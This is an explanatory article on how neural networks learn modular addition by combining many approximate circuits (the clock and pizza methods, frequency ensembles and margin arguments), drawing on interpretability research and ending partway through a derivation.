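# Why larger neural networks may combine many approximate algorithms instead of learning the simplest exact one

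## Algorithms inside networks, and what an ensemble does

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program corrects the weights little by little until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Nobody chooses the method the network learns for solving its task, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's inner workings to find out what it is. For tasks with a short exact solution, they often find that the network instead adds up many partial computations, each weak or noisy, to get the right answer.

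The best-studied task of this kind is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock, for example, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). A simple exact rule is to add the numbers and subtract p if the sum is p or more. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 internal units on the task with p = 23, and the network learned a different method. The weights of each unit traced a cosine wave over the numbers 0 to 22. Each unit gave only a noisy signal about the sum, but the noise cancelled when the network combined all 512, which the researchers describe as majority voting.

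A network of that size has more than enough room for the one-line rule, so why does training fill it with hundreds of rough signals instead?

### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes a typical small network for p = 97. Its input has 194 slots, 97 for each of the two numbers, and each number switches on one of its slots. The network has a single hidden layer of 256 units and 97 outputs, one per possible answer.

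The network outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible answer and predicts the answer with the highest score. The margin is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. If the right answer scores 9 and the best wrong answer scores 7, the margin is 2, and small disturbances will not change the prediction.

There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions for this network. The researchers trained it on 30% of them and kept the rest to test whether it had learned to add or had only memorised answers. They also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training and so disadvantages solutions that need large ones.

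Four hidden units are enough to represent the one-line rule, so lack of capacity does not keep a network from using it. One unit holds the sum a + b. Two more take a + b − (p − 1) and a + b − p as their inputs. After ReLU, their outputs differ by exactly 1 when the sum is at least p and by 0 otherwise, so the difference indicates when to subtract p. The fourth unit holds the constant 1. If z is the remainder that these units encode, the output layer can give each answer c the logit 2cz − c², which is highest at c = z and exceeds the next-best answer's logit by 1. This construction uses large weights, which weight decay penalizes. For p = 23, the largest is 2 × 22 × 23 = 1,012. Whether the four-unit network counts as simple depends on which of several competing definitions of simplicity is used.

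The puzzle concerns inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. An exact algorithm, used alone and with unlimited precision, gives the right answer on every input. An approximate algorithm, used alone, fails on some inputs or only roughly computes the answer. In most of machine learning, an ensemble is a set of separately trained models, but in the case of modular addition it means several procedures inside one network whose outputs the network adds to give its answer.

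### When a network implements an algorithm

A network's correct answers do not show which method it used to produce them. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives the example of a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and then add two, or it might add one and then double. No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two procedures, because 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are equal for every x. On the usual view, they differ in their intermediate step, so a network that implements the second should have some part that corresponds to x + 1.

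A part of the network can correlate with x + 1 and still play no role in what the network does, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out. A stronger test is to change the part and see whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both alike, or both different). A natural algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Suppose the network is given two matching pairs and correctly outputs yes. The researcher then runs it on another input whose first pair does not match, copies the activity of the part that supposedly stores "first pair alike", and pastes it into the original run. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should flip to no, although the original input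 has not changed. This swap is called an interchange intervention. The share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree measures how closely the network implements the algorithm, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this measure for approximate cases.

In trained networks, an algorithm's variables seldom correspond to tidy groups of units. Geiger and colleagues report that no set of individual units matched the variables for the pairs task, but that rotating the space of a layer's activity, so that the axes ran along mixtures of units, revealed them. Researchers therefore have to search for a mapping between network and algorithm, which makes the test easier to pass than it looks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They reached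 100% agreement on a language task using models that had random weights and could not do the task, because a flexible enough mapping can supply the computation by itself.

Restricting the mapping reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, adds two-digit numbers. They looked for the carried one, using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and found a two-dimensional slice of the model's activity that behaved as if it stored the carry. If it does, replacing its value during 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps of this kind worked well. But removing the slice altogether only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after removing random slices of the same size.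 The mapping had combined two directions that the model itself does not connect, one that separates carry problems from the others and one that moves the answer up or down by ten.

An ablation removes or overwrites a component to see what the network can no longer do. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For addition modulo p, the natural things to ablate are frequencies. A frequency k places each number n at the angle 2πkn/p on a circle, so k = 1 gives an ordinary clock face and a larger k spaces neighbouring numbers further apart. Two known ways of adding on such circles are called the clock and the pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks a network's frequencies by strength, keeps or removes the strongest few, and compares the resulting accuracy with the average from 20 random choices of frequencies, because removing almost anything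 may do some harm.

Ensembles make ablation results harder to interpret. If ten procedures contribute to an answer, removing one may leave the other nine able to produce it, so a small loss of accuracy does not prove that the removed procedure contributed nothing. *Parasite Features* calls the small drop it reports strong evidence rather than proof, because language models can compensate for missing components.

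A network that is nearly right can be described in two ways. Geiger and colleagues imagine one that matches the pairs algorithm except on a single input. Strictly, it implements a slightly different algorithm that includes the mistake. But it may be more informative to say that it implements the simple algorithm and sometimes fails, particularly if that description better predicts what the network does elsewhere. For modular addition, the network could be carrying out an exact algorithm imprecisely or an approximate algorithm faithfully. Greater precision should remove the errors in the first case but not in the second.

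Morrison proposes identifying a network's algorithm by how fast the network learns something new, rather than by searching for the algorithm's parts. A network can compute 2x + 2 by doubling x and then adding 2, or by adding 1 and then doubling. Switching to 4x + 2 takes one adjustment with the first method and two with the second, and the reverse is true for 4x + 4. Morrison trained two networks of identical design on the same data from different random starting weights. One was faster at the first change, and the other was faster at the second. Two networks are only a demonstration, but if the criterion is sound, the random starting weights can determine which algorithm a network learns.

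### Why averaging helps

Suppose that M estimators each report the right value plus an error. The errors are zero on average, each has variance s² (the average squared error), and any two of them have correlation r, where r = 0 means that they are unrelated and r = 1 that they are identical. Squaring the sum of the errors produces M² products. In M of these an error meets itself and contributes s² on average. In the other M(M − 1) it meets a different error and contributes r·s². Dividing the total by M² gives the variance of the averaged error:

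r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/M

With M = 10 and r = 0, the variance is 0.1·s², a tenth of a single estimator's. With M = 10 and r = 0.5, it is 0.5·s² + 0.05·s² = 0.55·s², so averaging ten estimators removes less than half of the variance. A hundred estimators bring it to 0.505·s², and no number of them brings it below 0.5·s². Averaging reduces only the second term of the formula, which is the part of the error that the estimators do not share, and leaves the shared part in the first term unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for panels of judges and uses it to calculate an effective number of members, M/(1 + (M − 1)r). Ten estimators with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the estimators share.

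Shared errors can make an ensemble much less accurate in practice. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports an error of about 0.66 for the combined COVID-19 forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). With 28 unbiased models whose errors were uncorrelated, the error would have been about 0.03.

Voting follows the same logic. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) gives a bound on the error of a majority vote when each classifier is wrong at most 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent. The majority's error is at most about 11% with 101 classifiers and about two in a billion with 1,001. The paper calls fully independent errors idealised and unrealistic, and the formula above shows why independence matters so much.

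The estimators discussed so far are separate, but a single network can also contain an ensemble. Averaging the outputs of ten networks, each with one hidden layer, is equivalent to using one network with a hidden layer ten times as wide. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) compares ensembles with single wide models for random-feature models, which are in effect networks whose hidden units keep their random starting weights while only the last layer learns. Once each model has more units than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many of them makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. When the total number of weights is limited, an ensemble and a single large model perform nearly the same. In this setting, a wide model already has the benefits an ensemble would provide. The theorem does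 not cover modular-addition networks whose hidden units settle on waves, because those units learn.

### Exact answers from rough predictors

An average of approximate numbers is still approximate, but rounding it can give an exact answer when the task has discrete answers. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves a result of this kind for operations on binary numbers, including addition and multiplication. Each training example is a single instruction, such as what to write when two bits are both 1. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 examples, although there are 4¹⁰ possible inputs, or a little over a million.

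The proof concerns networks with one hidden layer whose width tends to infinity. In that limit the output that a trained network gives for a particular bit follows a bell curve, because it depends on the random weights from which training began. The centre μ of the curve lies above zero if the bit should be 1, and at or below zero if it should be 0. Its spread σ may be large compared with μ, so any one network may well get the bit wrong. The remedy is to train N networks separately, average their outputs, and write 1 if the average is above zero and 0 otherwise. For a given input, every bit comes out right with probability at least 1 − δ provided that

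N ≥ 8 · max(σ²/μ²) · ln(2k′/δ)

where k′ is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and the maximum runs over inputs and bits. To take an invented case, if the spread is never more than twice the distance of μ from zero, then k′ = 40 and a 1% risk of failure call for 288 networks. To cover all inputs and every step of the procedure, N has to grow roughly with the square of the number of bits.

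Rounding at every step is important because an algorithm feeds its own results back in. A procedure that is right 99.9% of the time at each step gets through a thousand steps without error only 37% of the time. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) build on the earlier proof to run graph algorithms such as breadth-first search. They average the outputs of separately trained networks and round each result to 0 or 1 before the next step, so small errors don't accumulate. With enough networks, the probability that the whole run is free of error can be made as close to 1 as desired.

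These theorems show what averaging and rounding can achieve under favourable conditions. The networks receive the individual instructions, encoded so that they do not interfere with one another, whereas ordinary training supplies only questions and answers. In the 2025 result, longer numbers require retraining. Most importantly, the networks start from independent random weights and train separately, so their random errors are independent, which is the r = 0 case of the formula.

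A single network that learns modular addition in effect rounds its output by picking the highest logit. The output is exact as long as the combined noise moves every logit by less than half the margin. Because the network's units train together, their errors are not guaranteed to be independent. They can also be negatively correlated, which reduces the noise more than independence would. At a correlation of −1/(M − 1), the lowest possible, the formula gives a variance of zero because the errors cancel completely. He and colleagues found a similar arrangement in their 512 units. Among units with the same frequency, the starting points of the waves were almost evenly spaced around the circle, so much of the noise cancelled between units.

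## Two ways a network can add on a circle

Units that share a frequency work on the same circle, and together they can add numbers on it by the clock method or the pizza method. Researchers disagree about how different the two methods are, and about whether a network that uses several circles runs several algorithms or one.

### The clock

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. The transformer first turns each input number into a list of learned numbers, called an embedding. An attention layer then mixes the embeddings of the two inputs, a and b, in proportions that depend on the inputs. This lets attention in effect multiply a quantity computed from a by one computed from b. A layer of 512 ReLU units follows, and then an output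 layer produces the logits.

The researchers concluded that this network adds in three steps. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, so that the number n sits at angle wn on the circle.

1. The embedding places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b at the point (cos wb, sin wb).
2. The attention and ReLU layers multiply these coordinates to find the point at the angle w(a + b). Its coordinates are cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
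3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the remainder of a + b.

For example, 8 + 6 = 2 on a clock face, with p = 12 and k = 1. The number 8 is at 240°, the point (−0.5, −0.866), and 6 is at 180°, the point (−1, 0). Multiplying them as in step 2 gives (0.5, 0.866), the point at 60°, which represents 2. The multiplication adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same position as 60°, so the network never has to subtract p. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

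The trained network did this on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the scores. The right answer scores highest on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores nearly as high on one circle usually scores lower on others. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues used that sum in place of the real logits, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on unseen questions fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

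With unlimited precision, a single circle would be enough. When p is prime, each number has its own place on the circle at every frequency, so only the right answer scores 1. The clock on one circle is therefore an exact algorithm, but at p = 113 the right answer scores only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015, higher than the next one.

### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention always adds the two embeddings in equal parts, so it cannot multiply them. Both networks learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, so the one with constant attention must have learned to add angles without multiplying coordinates.

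The pizza method starts from the same two points on the circle but takes their average, the midpoint between them:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second bracket is a direction, at half the angle that the network needs. The factor in front sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre. If the factor is negative, the midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, 180° away. Doubling the angle solves both problems, because it turns half the angle into the whole and turns the 180° into a full turn. The score for each answer c is then

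|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. The name comes from the picture. The midpoints lie all over the inside of the circle like toppings, and those that belong to the same answer lie on a line through the centre, in two opposite slices.

The network can double an angle with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 are roughly the coordinates of a point at the doubled angle.

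For 8 + 6 on the clock face, the average of (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.433). This point lies at 210°, halfway between 180° and 240°, and 0.866 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is again 60°, the position of 2. The absolute values give the point (0.317, 0.612), which lies at 62.6° instead of 60°. The answer 2 still has the highest score, at 0.69, compared with 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1.

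Zhong and colleagues found three signs that the constant-attention network used this method. In a pizza, only the average of the two points matters, so nudging either point has the same effect on the logits. In a clock, the effect of nudging one point depends on where the other is, so the two effects generally differ. The researchers compared the effects on a scale where 1 means they point the same way. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary-attention network 0.33. The logit of the right answer also depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network, as the extra factor in the pizza formula implies. When the researchers left only one circle in this network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula for about 75%. Which method a network learns depends on its width and on how freely its attention can vary.

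### Where one pizza fails

The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The first pair should give 8 and the second 10, but the network cannot distinguish them because their midpoints are the same. With p = 12, a single pizza is therefore only an approximate algorithm.

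When p is odd, no pair is exactly opposite, so in theory the right answer always scores highest under the pizza formula. But for the most nearly opposite pairs at p = 59, the extra factor is only 0.027, which reduces the margin on one circle from the clock's value of about 0.0057 to 0.00015. Very little noise in the weights is then enough to make a wrong answer score highest.

To see what each circle contributes, Zhong and colleagues used a procedure they call circle isolation. They split the embeddings into principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and found that pairs of components formed circles. They then kept only certain circles in the embeddings and ran the rest of the network unchanged.

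With one circle, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of all questions correctly, compared with 1.7% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention scored 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b, though its logits varied somewhat with a + b. The researchers guess that this network adds the angles almost without noise but scores the answers less cleanly once the other circles are removed.

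The three circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44, so each was weakest at a different distance between a and b. Two numbers that differ by 26, such as 28 and 2, are almost opposite each other on the circle with frequency 17, where the pizza's factor is only 0.027. The factor for the same pair is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The network adds the scores from all three circles, so the two stronger scores compensate for the weak one. Zhong and colleagues describe this as error correction by ensembling.

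### Circles that cover for each other

The constant-attention network also had three other circles, one at twice the frequency of each main circle. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so two numbers 180° apart on the main circle are 360° apart on the accompanying one and therefore coincide. The accompanying circle's signal is thus strongest where the main circle's is weakest.

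On the clock face, 1 and 7 both move to 60° when the frequency doubles. The network takes their midpoint and flips its sign, which turns 60° into 240°, the position of the correct sum, 8, on the original circle. For 2 and 8, the midpoint is at 120° and the flipped point is at 300°, the position of the correct sum, 10. This step needs no absolute values because the averaged angle is already the one required.

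The accompanying circle gives the answer c the score −cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c), where w belongs to the main circle. The first factor, −cos w(a − b), is close to +1 when a and b are nearly opposite on the main circle, so the right answer gets a high score. It is −1 when a and b are equal, so the right answer gets the lowest score. For 1 + 1, for example, the accompanying circle alone would give 8.

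Each of the two circles fails on some inputs at p = 12, but their sum can be correct on every input. If the accompanying circle has half the weight of the main one, the combined score is cos w(a + b − c) times a factor that stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair of inputs. The two approximate algorithms then form an exact one, which resembles the clock algorithm much more than the pizza algorithm.

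In the trained network, the accompanying circles did little for accuracy. All six circles gave 100%, the three main ones 99.7% and the three accompanying ones 16.7%. (The isolation test also kept three circles but gave 91.4%, and the paper does not explain the difference.) The accompanying circles mattered a little more early in training. In a network trained for only 600 passes through the data, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the main circles grow out of lucky starting weights, that the accompanying circles then form to compensate for their weaknesses, and that weight decay later shrinks the accompanying circles because the main ones work without them.

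However, accuracy is a coarse measure of what a circle contributes, because it changes only when a prediction flips. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked at the logits of another network with constant attention and p = 59. If the network used only pizzas, the pizza formula should have matched its logits best, but it accounted for 86% of their variation, while the clock formula accounted for 98%. The clock formula fit better because most units also responded weakly to double their main frequency, and this weak response added a term of the same form as the accompanying circle's score. Yip and colleagues found the same doubling in about 84% of units across 151 networks that they trained from different random starts.

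A network that cannot multiply its inputs through attention can still produce clock-like logits, so the form of the logits alone does not show which method a network uses.

### An ensemble inside each circle

The absolute values in the worked example are a simplified version of what trained networks do. They require eight ReLU units, and the resulting angle can be wrong by up to 3.2°. On a clock face, where the numbers are 30° apart, this error doesn't change the answer. At p = 59 the numbers are only 6.1° apart, so an error of more than 3.05° moves the result closer to a neighbouring answer. At k = 1, for example, the eight units would give 2 when the correct sum is 3.

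Zhong and colleagues found that trained networks use more units than this, and in one network they counted 44 for a single circle. They calculated the total and showed that it came close to the doubled angle, but they did not explain why so many different units should add up to it.

Yip and colleagues explained this. In their main network, each unit responded mostly to one of four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). If we ignore the midpoint's distance from the centre, a unit computes ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)], where φ is the unit's phase, the place where its wave starts. The unit then adds to the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). In the trained weights, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase.

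A single unit is a poor adder. It is silent for half of all directions, and when it is active, the answer that it favours depends on its own phase and not on a and b. The inputs only determine how strongly it favours that answer. But if the network has a unit for every phase from −π to π, the sum over units becomes an integral with a simple value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos w(a + b − c)

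The right-hand side is the clock's score, up to a constant. A real network has a limited number of units, so it approximates the integral as the area under a curve, using one rectangle per unit. The unit's phase sets the rectangle's position, and its weights set the width. The estimate is better when the rectangles cover the whole range without large gaps, and the phases in the main network of Yip and colleagues were spread roughly evenly.

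The eight units in the worked example form the same sum, with phases 45° apart. With sixteen evenly spaced units, the largest error in the angle drops from 3.2° to about a third of a degree, which is small enough to separate the answers at p = 59. The error falls this fast because the errors of evenly spaced units cancel. If they were independent and random, doubling the number of units would shrink the error only by a factor of about 1.4.

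Yip and colleagues measured how far the sums in their main network were from the true integrals and found errors of 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also derived an upper bound on the error from the weights alone. This bound was much looser, at 48% to 70%, but it holds for all inputs. The account fits some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks, each unit had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Of the circles in those 100 networks, 82% had integration errors below 10%.

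A pizza network is therefore an ensemble at two levels. Within each circle, many units that cannot add on their own combine to produce a score. The network then sums the scores from several circles, each of which can add but does poorly on some inputs, to produce the logits.

### One template for clocks and pizzas

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Because 7 × 13 = 91, the two remainders always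 identify a single number in this range.

Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder in one of the divisions. A unit that traces a wave can pick out a coset. With p = 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every 6 numbers, so the unit responds equally to 0, 6, 12, 18 and so on. This does not work exactly if p is prime, because p then has no smaller divisors other than 1. With p = 67 and frequency 11, the wave has almost the same value at 6 as at 0, and the match gets gradually worse at 12 and 18. McCracken and colleagues call such a set, whose numbers sit close together on the circle for that frequency, an approximate coset.

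In their account, a network uses several frequencies, and the units of each frequency raise the scores of the answers in an approximate coset that contains the right one. Only the right answer is near the centre of every coset, so it gets the highest total score. The researchers call this template the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They compare it to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. On this view, a clock and a pizza differ only in implementation details.

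Part of their evidence comes from replacing the input to each first-layer unit, before ReLU, with a fitted formula: one wave over a plus one wave over b, both at the same frequency. With these replacements, the networks still answered every question correctly across a wide range of learning rates and weight-decay settings, whether they had constant attention, ordinary attention or no attention. In the deeper layers of transformers, the fits also needed waves over the sum a + b.

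The template also explains results that had looked like further algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers trained by Zhong and colleagues had embeddings that formed clean circles. The others showed lines or looping curves, which the researchers left for later study. McCracken and colleagues found that such curves appear when the two principal components on a plot come from different frequencies, so the underlying waves are the same as before. With p = 66, where exact cosets exist, networks learned the frequencies that produce them more often than others, as one would expect if training moves towards the Chinese Remainder Theorem where it can.

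Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock does not occur in practice. They proved that if the first-layer inputs are sums of two waves, the inputs for one frequency can take only two shapes. If each unit's two waves have the same phase, the inputs form a disc, the shape that the midpoints of a pizza fill. If the phases are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which records a and b separately. Neither shape is the circle that a clock would produce at this point in the network. Across hundreds of trained networks, the inputs formed discs whether attention was constant or ordinary, and the distributions of phases were almost the same. They also examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, including the one used as the example of a clock. Its first-layer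 inputs for one frequency also formed a disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of their variation.

This is strong evidence that the two networks start the computation in the same way. It does not by itself explain why, in the earlier tests, nudging the two inputs had similar effects in one network and different effects in the other. One possible reason is that a nudge moves a point off its circle, to a place where no real input lies, while the disc describes only real inputs. Two networks that agree on all real inputs can still respond differently elsewhere. Another possibility is that the later layers of the supposed clock remove the dependence on a − b, as the doubled frequencies do in the networks of Yip and colleagues.

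### Many algorithms or one with many parts

This debate mixes the question of whether different networks use the same algorithm with the question of whether the circles inside one network are separate algorithms or parts of a single one.

Whether the networks count as different depends on how much detail a description has to include. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem template covers both clocks and pizzas because it leaves out how a network gets from two points to a score. It also rules out little. The proof that units respond to approximate cosets applies to any unit whose input is a wave, so the substantial finding is that the units trace waves. The pizza formula predicts that a network with one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers, but the template does not. The more detailed description is therefore better for predicting which questions a damaged network will get wrong,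 while the template is more useful for deciding what to look for in a new network.

Swapping activity between two questions would test whether a supposed clock and a pizza work alike. At p = 59, both 10 + 20 and 2 + 28 equal 30, but the numbers are 10 apart in the first sum and 26 apart in the second. A researcher could run a network on 10 + 20 and paste in the activity of its frequency-17 units from 2 + 28. These units' contribution to the logits should stay the same in a clock, where it depends only on the sum, but shrink from 93% of its full strength to 3% in a pizza. The researcher would have to exclude the doubled frequency from the calculation, since it could hide the difference. If the contribution shrank equally in both networks, the case for two algorithms would be weak.

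When p is prime, a single circle can add two numbers on its own. It takes in both numbers and gives every possible answer a different score, and its formula puts the right one first by a very small margin. By contrast, one remainder in the real Chinese Remainder Theorem is not enough to identify a number. Knowing that a number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 leaves 13 candidates below 91, and more precise arithmetic will not reduce them. A circle with frequency 11 and p = 66 has the same limitation, because it gives eleven answers exactly the same score.

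The 32.8% result for one circle at p = 59 fits this description. It is far above chance, and the failures depend on a − b as the pizza formula predicts. For networks with a prime p, "many algorithms" therefore describes the circles more accurately, provided that it means many copies of one method at different frequencies. It would be wrong to describe the units within a circle this way, since a single unit cannot add.

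The wrong answers of a one-circle network provide a further check that doesn't require idealising the network. At frequency 17 and p = 59, neighbours on the circle differ by 7. If the circle is a complete but noisy adder, wrong answers to a question whose correct answer is 30 should mostly be 23 or 37, and errors should be concentrated among pairs a and b that are nearly opposite on the circle. If the circle only identifies a group of candidates, the errors should spread over the whole group and be about equally common however far apart a and b are.

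## Why several frequencies beat one

When p is prime, a single clock ranks the right answer first on every question, but only by a very small margin. Several clocks at different frequencies can produce a far larger margin, even if their combined scores are no higher than the single clock's.

### The margin at p = 59

Suppose the amplitudes of a network's clocks add up to 1, so the right answer gets a total score of 1. If m frequencies share this amplitude equally, each clock contributes 1/m times its cosine. An answer that is wrong by d then scores the average of cos(2πkd/59) over the frequencies k in use. The margin is 1 minus the highest score of any wrong answer.

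With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers, one place away on the circle, score cos(2π/59) = 0.9943, so the margin is 0.0057. A different frequency changes which answers are neighbours on the circle but not how close they are.

Now take the frequencies 3, 15 and 17. These are the main circles of the constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues, because frequency 44 produces the same cosine as 59 − 44 = 15. The strongest competitor is the answer that is wrong by 20:

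- At frequency 3, it is 3 × 20 = 60 places away. This is one place more than a full turn, so it scores 0.994.
- At frequency 15, it is 300 places away, or five turns and 5 places, and scores 0.862.
- At frequency 17, it is 340 places away, or 14 places short of six turns, and scores 0.080.

The average is 0.645, so the margin is 0.355, more than 60 times the margin of a single clock.

The choice of frequencies matters as well as their number. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, an answer that is off by 1 is close to the right one on all three circles. It scores 0.994, 0.977 and 0.949, which on average is only 0.026 below the right answer's score of 1.

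There are 29 different frequencies at p = 59, since k and 59 − k give the same cosine. If the network uses all of them, every wrong answer gets the same score. The cosines of 59 evenly spaced points on a circle add up to zero. The point at angle zero contributes 1, and the other 58 form 29 pairs with equal cosines, so the 29 cosines, one from each pair, add up to −1/2. Their average is −1/58, and the margin is 1 + 1/58 = 59/58, or about 1.017.

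No other way of dividing the amplitude gives a larger margin. At every frequency, the scores of the 59 possible answers add up to zero. If the right answer scores 1, the 58 wrong ones average −1/58. The highest of their scores is at least that average, so the margin reaches its maximum only when all the wrong answers tie.

These figures are for clocks. A pizza's margin varies from question to question, but extra frequencies increase it too. For 28 + 2, the margin rises from 0.00015 with a single pizza at frequency 17 to about 0.025 with three pizzas, at frequencies 3, 15 and 17, each with a third of the amplitude.

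### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues estimated how many frequencies a network needs if it picks them at random. Let δ be the required margin as a share of the total amplitude, and ρ the probability of reaching it. Then m frequencies are enough if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a margin of at least 0.156 with probability one half, the formula simplifies to m > ln p. (The exact value of δ is π/e³, which makes the denominator 2, and ln(2 − 2ρ) = ln 1 = 0.) At p = 59, ln p is 4.08, so five frequencies are enough. At p = 113, it is 4.73, which also gives five, the number that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. For p around a million, 14 frequencies are enough.

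A wrong answer can score close to the correct one only if it is near the top of almost every circle. Each additional random frequency reduces the probability of this by a roughly constant factor. Because there are p − 1 wrong answers, the number of frequencies needed to keep all their scores well below the correct answer's grows only with the logarithm of p.

The formula is only approximate. The proof replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, and assumes that all frequencies have the same amplitude. The researchers call the argument a heuristic and note that the choice of δ and ρ changes the result considerably. The logarithmic growth is more reliable than the exact number the formula gives.

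No fixed number of frequencies is enough for every p. For example, a network might use three frequencies when p is slightly more than a million. If each circle is divided into 99 equal arcs, there are 99³ = 970,299 combinations of arcs. That is fewer than the number of possible answers, so at least two answers share a combination. When one of them is the right answer, the other is less than 1/99 of a turn away on all three circles, so the margin is below 1 − cos(2π/99), or about 0.002.

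McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013, as well as networks without attention, and found that the number of learned frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve, as predicted. Single-frequency networks were rare and appeared only at the edge of the training settings the researchers searched. Networks that learned more frequencies had larger margins on average.

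### Cancelling the noise of single units

The calculations so far assume clean clock scores, but a single unit produces a clock score mixed with a lot of noise. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives explicit weights for a one-hidden-layer network that removes this noise by adding up the outputs of many units. The units square their input instead of applying ReLU, which makes the mathematics easier.

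Each unit has a frequency k, with w = 2πk/p as before, and random phases φ₁ and φ₂ for its two inputs. It adds the waves cos A and cos B, where A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂, and squares the result:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Only the term cos(A + B) contains the sum a + b. The unit then multiplies everything by its output weight for the answer c, which is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). The phases in the output weight match those in cos(A + B), so one part of the product is free of them:

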